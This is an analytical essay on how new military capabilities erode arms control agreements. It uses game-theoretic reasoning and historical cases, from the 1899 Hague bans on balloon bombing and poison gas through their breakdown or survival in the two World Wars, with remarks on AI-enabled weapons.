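# How new military capabilities can erode arms control agreements, from the Hague declarations to AI

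## Why states keep arms control agreements, and when a new capability changes that

An arms control agreement is a treaty, declaration or informal understanding by which states limit the development, number, deployment or use of a weapon. States have made such agreements about bullets, poison gas, battleships, submarines, nuclear missiles, biological weapons and landmines, and over the past decade or so diplomats have argued about rules for weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). No world government enforces these agreements. A state keeps one while doing so seems to serve it better than breaking it. A new military capability can change that judgement by raising what a government expects to gain from breaking the rule, making cheating harder to detect, or making the rule look outdated.

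Agreements of this kind are rare. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 written ones since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a historical survey from a Washington think tank, sort them by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. A nonproliferation treaty keeps the underlying technology from spreading. A ban forbids a weapon, or a use of it, outright. A limitation treaty lets states build the weapon but caps the number. Other agreements restrict only how armed forces may use the weapon in war.

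Governments also sign arms control agreements for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and notes that policymakers have usually pursued several of these at once. Two parties can therefore value the same treaty for different reasons, and a new weapon may make it no longer worth keeping for one of them but not for the other.

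### What holds an agreement up

Arms control agreements have no court or police force to enforce them, so they depend on reciprocity, verification, reputation and legitimacy. The importance of each varies from case to case.

Reciprocity is restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind. It can work without a treaty. During the First World War the German army withdrew its sawback bayonet, whose serrated edge reportedly caused grievous wounds, after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found carrying one. More systematically, the political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* reports his finding that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped,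 mainly by making clear to both sides what was forbidden, and democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a rule after an opponent broke it. But Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Whether a rule is legally binding seems to matter much less, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and have kept to informal export-control arrangements for decades.

Reciprocity requires each side to know what the other is doing. Parties verify this by means ranging from satellites to on-site inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has rights of access. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. At the third, states can only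 raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight. Negotiators produced 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

These figures deserve some caution because they come from a two-day research exercise in April 2026. The total of 128 is also far below Vaynman's 225, so much depends on what one counts as an agreement. States may still monitor each other under agreements with "no oversight". The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provisions, perhaps because, as Scharre and Lamberth suggest, its signatories assumed that they could watch each other build battleships. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has no inspectors either, and many states still renounce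 using such bullets in war. The count does establish that most agreements lack formal verification and that states have nearly stopped creating new verification arrangements.

Reputation works more slowly. A government known to cheat will have trouble finding partners for its next agreement, while successful agreements tend to lead to others, as the American and Soviet treaties of the Cold War probably did. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that reputation matters much during a war, when fear of reprisal is the main restraint.

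Legitimacy is the belief among states that a rule is fair and workable, and that they should obey it even without fear of punishment. Of the reasons states keep agreements, it is the hardest to measure and sometimes the hardest to explain. Prohibitions on poison are ancient and exist across cultures, though it is unclear why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. States accept a ban on lasers that permanently blind, yet permit weapons that kill. Maas, a legal scholar who has compared military AI with the history of nuclear weapons, argues that norms embedded in institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can start the process of arms control. If he is right, gains and losses only partly explain why states comply.

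### Military value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether states agree to restrain a weapon depends on how desirable and how feasible restraint is. Desirability depends on how the weapon's perceived military value compares with its perceived horribleness. Its perceived military value is what decision-makers expect to gain from it, rightly or wrongly. Its horribleness can lie in the injuries it causes, its danger to civilians, or its tendency to upset the political order or provoke a war. Each government wants to keep the weapon for itself and deny it to its enemies, and has to decide which it wants more.

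Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than chemical weapons, but they are also uniquely effective, so nuclear disarmament has failed while most states have given up gas. States do sometimes give up weapons that have military value. Gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing and spoil their aim. Most states gave it up anyway because the suffering it causes and the prospect of retaliation outweighed that advantage.

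Feasibility requires a clear line between what is permitted and what is not. The parties must be able to comply, including during a war, and to find out whether others are complying. An agreement is also more feasible when fewer states have to consent to it. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon against some targets and forbid it against others. The American-Soviet treaties were complicated and still worked for a time, but they had only two parties and governed what each could build or deploy in peacetime.

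This scheme draws on two earlier lists. One, by the legal scholar Sean Watts, contains six properties that affect how easily a weapon can be regulated: effectiveness, novelty, how widely armed forces have deployed it, whether ordinary military medicine can treat its wounds, how much it disrupts the social or military order, and notoriety. Weapons are harder to regulate if they are effective, if they are widely deployed, or if they cause wounds that field hospitals already know how to treat. Notoriety makes regulation easier, and the record on novelty is mixed. In Watts's account, powerful states often try to suppress disruptive weapons but rarely succeed.

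Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, is concerned with bans in particular. Her eight factors, as Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, are:

- whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- whether it is inherently indiscriminate;
- whether it has demonstrated military or strategic usefulness;
- whether it is the only means to some end;
- whether the ban is narrow and clear;
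- whether an earlier treaty or regulation already covers the weapon;
- what advocacy groups and the public think;
- how many states join the ban, and which ones.

An earlier treaty helps a later ban succeed unless new technology has made the weapon more useful militarily. Crootof applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. She expects states to refuse to give up a weapon that is both lawful and uniquely effective.

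All three accounts list usefulness at or near the top. This ranking may be circular, since observers often judge how useful a weapon was after learning whether states gave it up. The lists also give little indication of quantities, such as how much more detection would be needed to compensate if a weapon became somewhat more useful.

### The compliance condition

A simple repeated game can explain why states keep arms control agreements. Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon. In each period when both comply, each receives a payoff R. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater receives a larger payoff T for that period, and the other side detects the cheating with probability p. Detection ends the agreement permanently, and from the next period on both states receive P, the payoff from an unrestrained arms race, which is lower than R. The discount factor δ, between 0 and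 1, is how much a payoff in the next period counts relative to the same payoff now.

Cheating for one period gains the state T − R. With probability p it then loses R − P in every later period. A loss of R − P that begins next period and never ends has a present value of δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), so a state that reasons this way will comply as long as

T − R ≤ p × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

or, dividing both sides by R − P,

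**(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ δp/(1 − δ)**

The left side is the temptation to cheat relative to the loss per period if the agreement collapses, and the right side is the strength of the threat. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every period until it is caught.

If R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.27/0.1 = 2.7. Since R − P is 2, the agreement survives as long as the temptation T − R is at most 5.4, which means T can be as high as 8.4. A new capability that raises T to 9 breaks the agreement unless p also rises to at least one third. A capability that leaves T unchanged but helps cheaters hide, cutting p to 0.1, lowers the limit on T to 4.8. An agreement with T = 6, well below the original limit, would then fail.

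| Change from the starting case | Highest T at which compliance holds |
|---|---|
| None (R = 3, P = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.3) | 8.4 |
| Detection improves to p = 1/3 | 9.0 |
| Detection worsens to p = 0.1 | 4.8 |
| An arms race looks less bad: P = 2 | 5.7 |
| Restraint looks less useful: R = 2.5 | 6.55 |
| The future counts for less: δ = 0.8 | 5.4 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the incentive to comply can change. A state that expects a new weapon to help it win an arms race has a higher P, so it loses less if the agreement collapses. A rule that looks outdated has a lower R, which both increases the gain from cheating and reduces the loss from getting caught. War tends to lower δ, because a government that may not survive the year has little reason to care about the following decade.

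The game assumes that detection automatically leads to punishment, which is doubtful. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after the other side has stopped. States may also hesitate to reveal a violation because the evidence would expose how they found it, according to research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson cited in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, another article in the Texas National Security Review. So p should be read as the chance that a violation is detected and met with a response. If half of all detected violations in the starting case go unanswered, p falls to 0.15 and the limit on T drops from 8.4 to 5.7. The sceptics' point affects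 how strong the threat of punishment is, but does not show that the threat is always empty.

The inequality leaves out several other things. Governments act on the payoffs they expect, and with a new weapon their estimates can be far too high or too low. Some may refuse to give up a capability whose value nobody yet knows. The ministries, armed forces and parties within a state also have different payoffs, and elections or coups can change the whole calculation. Vaynman argues that such upheavals can even make an agreement more likely when they leave adversaries less sure of each other's intentions. A state may then risk an agreement with a rival that had seemed certain to cheat, provided that it includes intrusive monitoring. The inequality also omits legitimacy and third parties. In a treaty with a hundred members, ending the agreement to punish one cheat also punishes everyone who kept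 it, and the members may disagree about whether anyone cheated.

### Why states refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often decline inspections that would make cheating easier to detect. In its model, one state may arm in secret, and another may respond by arming or going to war. For a deal to hold, monitoring must reveal enough to deter secret arming, which is the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much about the inspected state's other forces and weaknesses that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which is the security requirement. When monitoring cannot meet both requirements, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

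In the simple game above, with the same starting values for R, P and δ, a cheating payoff T larger than 21 breaks the agreement even when detection is certain, because the cheater still gains for one full period. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, find that if inspection had no side effects, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other state learns of any arming at once and is no worse off than it would have been without a deal, and until then the two can share what they save by not racing. On this view, fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control fails, and the explanation must include the harmful side effects of inspection.

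Iraq in the 1990s shows how inspections that verify disarmament can also threaten a government's survival. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein personally. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone would have shown his enemies how to reach him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

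Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but never their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count hulls. But a factory for commercial aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, and checking that it had not would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, who could have revealed its shortages. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible once negotiators had replaced "anytime anywhere" inspections with narrower procedures that revealed less.

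The archival evidence for the trade-off is good, but how much it explains overall is less certain. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though nobody has shown that the trade-off caused that share. Coe and Vaynman also mainly explain why states fail to reach agreements, whereas erosion concerns agreements they already have, but the same reasoning applies. The faster a state could acquire a forbidden weapon, and the more that weapon would shift the balance of power, the closer the monitoring has to be. A capability that shortens breakout, the rapid move from compliance to a militarily significant forbidden capability, can therefore make existing inspections inadequate, and the inspected state may refuse to accept tougher ones.

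Better monitoring technology can sometimes make arms control agreements easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* predicts that tools which work from outside a country's borders will do this, since they require no new access. Tools that operate inside a country help if the inspecting state can prove that they collect only the agreed data, but they do harm if they collect data indiscriminately. Technology that improves concealment makes agreements less likely, because it increases the amount of access that verification requires.

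### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Like the aircraft factory, almost all military technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. We can therefore learn little from the label alone about which weapons states can control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on the physical features of the two versions, whether they are developed separately, how their users deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and what they see is more damaging to the host when integration is high, because the same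 sites and components also serve many other purposes.

To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed character over time and count as more than one case, which brings the total to 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses, military or civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with varied forms of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, policed by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
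| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it, even though a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Nuclear facilities are separate from the rest of a country's forces and industry, so inspectors who visit them learn little else of military value.

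Space technology shows how a weapon can move from one cell to another. In the early 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was confident that it could spot a nuclear weapon in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars such weapons, therefore has no provision for verifying what is in orbit. By the late 1970s satellites were serving ordinary military operations and commerce, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that cooperative monitoring would involve disclosures that could pose an unacceptable risk. Relations between the superpowers were also poor for much of this period,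 but they still signed treaties on long-range missiles in 1979 and intermediate-range missiles in 1987, while failing to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

The two studies differ on why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but the SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets themselves. The Soviet Union had begun putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space launchers grew larger and stayed on well-known pads, so American analysts could tell the two apart. Either change would raise p, and both probably did.

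The evidence is strongest as a comparison of broad types. One of the four cells holds only two cases and another only five, and Vaynman and Volpe assigned the cases to cells themselves. They count the Biological Weapons Convention, the one agreement in the dead zone, as support for their theory because it is so hard to verify, though one might reply that states did sign it. They claim only that technology narrows the range of agreements open to negotiators, not that it determines the outcome. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the signs of military use are hidden in software that has many other uses, and they suggest that states regulate observable behaviour instead of possession. Proposals to monitor the computing hardware behind large AI models also aim to give inspectors something they can count.

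### How agreements erode

*International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas, 2019) distinguishes three effects that new technology can have on law. In legal development, states patch the rules to cover a new device or practice. In displacement, technology takes over part of the work of law itself, for example by automating how states make or enforce rules. In destruction, technology erodes a body of law by creating situations that the rules do not fit and by changing states' incentives to comply. Maas thought that patching could in principle deal with many of the problems AI raises, and that displacement was unlikely. In practice he expected destruction in some key areas, because the gaps would be hard to patch and AI's strategic capabilities would weaken powerful states' reasons for complying. His forecast rests more on argument than on cases.

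An arms control agreement erodes when it stops constraining what states do, which can happen in five ways. One is a **secret violation**, which makes sense for a state when the gain is large and the chance of detection is small. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Another is an **open breach**, which happens when a state no longer fears the response or expects others to breach the agreement anyway, as when air forces bombed undefended cities in the Second World War.

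A **workaround** gives a state the forbidden advantage while keeping it within the agreement's text, through a loophole, an unregulated category or a new reading. New technology creates many workarounds because drafters can only describe weapons they know or can imagine. Cheating in the simple game risks the agreement's collapse if the other side detects it, whereas a state that uses a workaround can act openly and deny that it has broken anything. **Withdrawal or lapse** ends a state's obligation lawfully, either because the state gives notice or because it lets the agreement expire.

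The last route is **failure to agree on a needed rule**. The parties comply with the agreement and stay in it, but weapons change and they cannot extend it to cover the new ones. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, still bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not stop a state from building a spacecraft that can disable another country's satellites.

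## The 1899 bans on bombing from balloons and on poison gas

In the summer of 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague, at the Russian emperor's invitation, to discuss disarmament and the laws of war. They could not agree to limit armies or navies, but they banned two weapons that hardly existed. One declaration forbade dropping explosives from balloons, and another forbade shells filled with poison gas. The balloon ban lapsed within a few years, and by 1945 air forces had levelled whole cities. The gas ban collapsed in 1915, but states revived it after the First World War, and the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War almost entirely kept to it.

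### What the delegates agreed

The balloon ban, Declaration (IV,1), prohibited "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons", or by similar new methods, for five years. The gas ban, Declaration (IV,2), prohibited the use of projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or ..." and had no time limit. Both declarations applied only in wars between their parties and stopped applying once a non-party joined the war.

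According to William Hull's early history *The Two Hague Conferences*, a Dutch general said that attack from the air resembled treachery because troops could not guard against it, and a French general worried about civilians. A subcommittee voted almost unanimously to ban bombing from balloons permanently. A week later Captain William Crozier, an American ordnance officer who had voted with the majority, asked for a five-year limit.

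Crozier argued that nobody could steer the balloons of 1899. They carried little, and their bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike, so states would lose nothing by forbidding them. But a balloon that could be steered might one day deliver explosives to the decisive point of a battle at the decisive moment, which he thought would shorten the fighting and spare people away from the battle. Crozier knew of no such machine, and thought it unwise to permanently ban an untried weapon. If later aircraft still proved indiscriminate, states could renew the ban. Russia proposed a ten-year ban without success, and the conference unanimously adopted a five-year one. In *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, Frederick Holls, secretary to the American delegation, explained that the short term preserved "liberty of action" as invention progressed. Historians have disagreed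 about whether Crozier supported or opposed a permanent ban, perhaps because he took both positions within a week.

The great powers were much less willing to give up weapons they expected to work. The conference rejected a ban on new high explosives by twelve votes to nine. It also considered banning automatic muskets, which inventors had developed but no army had adopted. Nine states were in favour, six were opposed and six abstained. Russia was the only great power in favour, and Holls concluded that no other great power would accept a restriction on military improvements when efficiency was at stake.

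Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused any ban on gas for three reasons. Nobody had a practical gas shell, so nobody could know whether it would be decisive or would injure men more than war required. People had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, yet every army and navy now used them. And he saw no sense in worrying about suffocating men with gas while accepting that a torpedo could drown four or five hundred sailors at midnight. His first reason, that a future weapon's effects were unknown, was the one Crozier had used to argue for a temporary ban.

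Supporters of the gas ban compared gas shells to poisoned drinking water, and argued that in a besieged city they would kill more civilians than ordinary shells. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, privately found the argument about cities stronger than Mahan's reply, but felt that as a layman he could not overrule the experts. His government, in its instructions, also doubted that countries at war would resist the temptation to break such a promise. The United States voted no. Britain had made its support conditional on unanimity, so it also voted no, and accepted the declaration only in 1907.

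During the drafting, an Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that all explosives give off harmful gas. The Russian sponsor answered that the ban would cover only shells made to spread gas, not those that released some when they burst. The final text therefore defined the banned shells by their purpose, and it applied only to projectiles.

### How the balloon ban lapsed

The balloon declaration expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. By the time a second conference met at The Hague in 1907, inventors had built the steerable aircraft that Crozier had imagined. Delegates heard that a German airship had flown at thirty miles an hour. The French prime minister and war minister had flown over Paris for two hours in the airship *La Patrie* and decided to attach an airship corps to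 the forts on the German frontier.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban, and the powers divided largely according to their air strength. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) describes France as the leading air power of the day, Germany as having a significant airship fleet, and Russia as a fast-growing third. All three voted against renewal, while Britain and the United States, which had almost no military aircraft, voted for it. The renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and was to last until the end of a third peace conference.

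States' demand for reciprocity also weakened the ban before anyone had dropped a bomb. Germany had supported renewal in committee on condition that everyone agreed, and Hull thought French opposition probably turned Germany against it. Japan abstained because the great military powers were not unanimous. Its delegates saw little use in binding Japan towards some powers when it would have to keep perfecting air warfare against the others. Italy voted for renewal but did not sign. Of the great powers, only Britain and the United States ratified.

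France preferred to restrict targets rather than aircraft. The conference added the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns, which extended the ban to attacks from the air. Pilots could now bomb any defended place, but nobody had settled what counted as a defence against aircraft.

Crozier's time limit therefore made the balloon ban easier to abandon. France and Germany could have left a permanent declaration with a year's notice, but only by publicly renouncing a humanitarian rule in peacetime. Because the ban expired automatically, its supporters had to persuade every power to accept it again, just as the weapon was becoming useful.

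### From Libya to the bombing of cities

On 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire over Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw four small bombs from his aeroplane at Ottoman positions near Tripoli. Historians usually treat this as the first bombing from an aeroplane in war. Italy had not signed the renewed declaration against bombing from balloons, so the attack did not violate it.

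A German Zeppelin attacked the Belgian city of Liège in August 1914 and killed nine civilians. The raid broke neither Hague prohibition, because the 1899 declaration had expired and Germany had never accepted the 1907 one, although Scharre and Lamberth present it as a disregard of both. Germany went on to send 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids against Britain, which killed about 1,400 people and achieved little militarily. But they frightened Londoners badly, and this fear affected what British airmen later expected of bombing.

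Between the wars, expectations for bombing rose far beyond the evidence. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that people under air attack would rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without any basis, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. If bombers would always get through and could end a war in days, the best plan was to strike the enemy's cities first. Britain built long-range bombers partly for this reason, while the German air force concentrated on supporting armies in the field.

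Delegates at The Hague also drafted a new code of air warfare in 1923, which forbade bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. It barred airmen from attacking a target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Refineries, railway stations and factories stood in or beside cities, and the bombs of the time could not reliably hit them. Near the front, however, the code allowed airmen to bomb a town when the troops gathered there were important enough to justify the danger to its people. No government formally adopted the code.

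Restraint still lasted for a while in 1939 and 1940. Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Germany then bombed Warsaw and argued that the Hague rule on undefended places did not protect the city because it had defences. Poland could do little to retaliate, but Britain had bombers, and Hitler was more careful with it. He ordered his air force not to start an air war against Britain and kept the decision on terror attacks for himself.

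The limits broke down in stages. A German raid on Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about a thousand people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began bombing industrial targets in German cities, but its crews aimed so poorly that in practice they were bombing the cities themselves. On the night of 24 August, several German bombers got lost and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

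Scharre and Lamberth conclude that accident, miscalculation and anger ended the restraint, and that neither government suddenly decided it would gain by attacking civilians. This seems right about the sequence in 1940, and it counts against a simple version of the erosion thesis. But expectations about bombing had earlier helped governments justify building the bombers and left them with no clear line between a factory and the streets around it, so a navigation error could look deliberate.

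The balloon declaration is still formally in force. The US War Department announced in May 1942 that it "is not binding and will not be observed". But the renewed ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, and the United States and China remain parties. In 2025 Ukraine used cheap balloons with satellite-positioning equipment to attack Russian oil refineries. Neither Ukraine nor Russia had agreed to the ban. Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, wants the United States to withdraw formally so that it can develop similar weapons without appearing to break its word.

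### Chlorine at Ypres

Unlike the balloon ban, the gas declaration was in force when war came in 1914, and the main European belligerents were parties to it. French troops threw tear-gas grenades in August, but the gas dispersed in the open air and had no effect. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops, also without effect. On 31 January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, but the attack failed because the chemical liquefied in the cold.

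On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine into a breeze blowing towards the French and British lines. Chlorine forms hydrochloric acid when it meets moisture, so it burned men's lungs and eyes. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the gas killed or injured 6,000 French troops. The survivors fled, leaving a gap in the line. Germany failed to exploit it, partly because its infantry hesitated to walk into the gas, which had also killed and injured many of the men who released it.

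Britain and France called the attack a violation of international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and that its men had used cylinders. That reading of the text was correct. Scharre and Lamberth object that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, but those shells also carried shrapnel or explosive, so a lawyer could have argued that spreading gas was not their sole purpose. The workaround did not spare Germany a response. Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos a few months later, and both sides soon fired gas from artillery and stopped pretending to comply.

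German commanders had two reasons to think gas worth the risk. By the spring of 1915 all the armies were stuck in trenches and desperate for a way to break through. Mahan had been right that nobody could judge the weapon before trying it, and for Germany that uncertainty became a reason to try it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had falsely reported a French artillery shell that released poison gas, and the reports may have encouraged Germany to hurry. In terms of the compliance condition, Germany had a high and very uncertain estimate of the gain from cheating, and a low estimate of what continued restraint was worth.

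Gas soon lost much of its military value because of masks. The panic at Ypres had depended on surprise and on soldiers having no protection. Once soldiers had masks and had learned to put them on at the first warning, a gas cloud killed far fewer of them. The attacking troops also had to wear masks to advance, so gas hampered both sides. A change in the wind could blow the cloud back, as happened to the British at Loos. Chemists responded with phosgene, which was 18 times as toxic as chlorine, and with mustard gas, which blisters the skin, so a mask protects only partly against it, but the enemy could make these gases too.

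By the end of the First World War the belligerents had fired 66 million gas shells and developed 21 toxic agents. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's dead, and had little influence on who won.

### The Geneva Protocol and its conditions

Some soldiers wanted to keep gas anyway. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought it as sportsmanlike as the machine gun. Most governments disagreed. In 1922 the five main victors of the war signed a treaty banning gas warfare and regulating submarines, but France never ratified it and it did not take effect. Negotiators put the same ban on gas into the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

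The Protocol forbade the use in war of all poisonous gases, however an army delivered them. This removed the legal distinction between cylinders and shells that had undermined the earlier ban at Ypres. But the Protocol forbade only use, so states could still develop, manufacture and store gas.

Many states made even this promise conditional. Lamberth and Scharre cite Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which declared on joining that they would no longer consider themselves bound if an enemy broke the rule. In effect, these reservations turned a ban on using gas into a promise not to use it first. Critics could fairly say that the parties had not renounced the weapon, but the reservations also made the penalty for cheating explicit and gave each state a lawful reason to keep gas for retaliation. A state considering a gas attack knew that its enemy had stocks of gas and had declared a right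 to use them in response.

The Protocol also left large gaps. Japan and the United States signed it but did not ratify it until the 1970s, so neither was a party during the Second World War. Italy was a party but still used mustard gas in 1935 and 1936 against Ethiopia, which had no gas to retaliate with.

### Why Germany held back its nerve agents

When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each eventually held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and there were a few isolated incidents in Poland. Otherwise, the armies kept their gas in storage through six years of total war.

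Germany in the Second World War is the hardest case for the view that new capabilities erode agreements, because it had a much deadlier chemical weapon than its enemies and did not use it against them. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader, who was looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles, including those it needs to breathe, and a very small dose can kill. They also act through the skin, so a mask alone does not protect against them. Germany made roughly 12,000 tons of tabun during the war. The Allies had no nerve agents and discovered the German stocks only as the war ended.

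Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation. Each side expected that if it used gas, the other would too, making the war worse for everybody without helping anyone win. From 1943 Allied bombers could reach most German cities, where civilians had far less protection from gas than soldiers did. The German army also depended heavily on horses, which are difficult to shield from gas. Other cases are consistent with this explanation. Italy and Japan used gas against opponents who could not retaliate in kind, as did Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s and the Syrian government more recently.

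But Britain and Germany had also feared retaliation for bombing each other's cities, and they did it anyway. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that enemies who cannot negotiate still coordinate most easily on a simple rule. "No gas" is such a rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. Governments could also lock gas shells in central depots, so a lost pilot was unlikely to start a gas war the way lost pilots had helped start the Blitz.

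A mistake probably strengthened the German fear. In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist who managed tabun production, what gases the Allies had. According to Ambros's postwar account, he answered that they could produce more of the older gases than Germany could, and that they probably knew about nerve agents too, since chemists had published on related compounds for decades. He was wrong about the nerve agents, and the error may have mattered a great deal, because a government that thinks its rival has the same weapon expects no advantage from using it first. But the error cannot fully explain Germany's restraint. Germany had held back mustard gas since 1939, and Allied mustard gas would have been a frightening answer to tabun even if Hitler had known the truth.

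In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares bombing, submarine warfare and gas in the Second World War. He argues that restraint depended mostly on each service's organisational culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. The Royal Air Force believed in strategic bombing and pressed for it. The German army believed in fast offensives, which contaminated ground would slow down, and neither it nor the British army had prepared seriously for gas. When Churchill asked his military planners in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on Germany, they advised against it.

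Legro's comparison is valuable because the countries and the war are the same while the outcomes differ. But it cannot easily separate culture from military value. Armies may have disliked gas because they remembered how little it had achieved between 1915 and 1918, in which case their culture largely reflected that experience.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that neither retaliation nor usefulness explains why governments treated gas differently from other weapons. Bombs and flamethrowers also caused terrible deaths and invited reprisals, but no comparable rule developed against them. Price traces the difference to 1899. Because delegates condemned gas shells before any army had a working one, gas was already a forbidden weapon when it was first used in war, and its users had to offer a justification, as Germany did at Ypres. Between the wars, promoters of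 gas exaggerated its powers to win funding, which frightened the public further. Political disapproval then discouraged armies from training with gas and planning around it. On Price's account, the norm helped to produce the military dislike that Legro describes.

The strongest evidence for Price's argument comes from the Pacific. The United States was not bound by the Protocol, and by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, yet American forces did not use gas in the bloody battles for the Japanese islands. In 1943, Roosevelt had publicly ruled out using it first. But American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan, and the war ended before anyone had to decide.

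The norm is much less convincing as a direct restraint on Germany's leaders, whose government murdered enormous numbers of people in gas chambers during the Holocaust. Being gassed as a soldier in 1918 plainly gave Hitler no general horror of gas, though popular accounts sometimes credit that experience for his restraint on the battlefield.

Germany therefore probably refrained from using gas mainly because its leaders feared retaliation and expected to gain little, though the norm also set a clear limit and helped to keep the armies unprepared to break it. This explanation fits the last months of the war less well, because the threat of reprisal should no longer have deterred a regime that was about to fall. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that several Nazi leaders pressed for gas at that stage, and that he and others obstructed them by stopping production. Speer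 was on trial for his life and had a strong motive to present himself favorably. If he was telling the truth, the final restraint depended partly on officials who did not want to be held responsible, after the defeat, for the use of gas.

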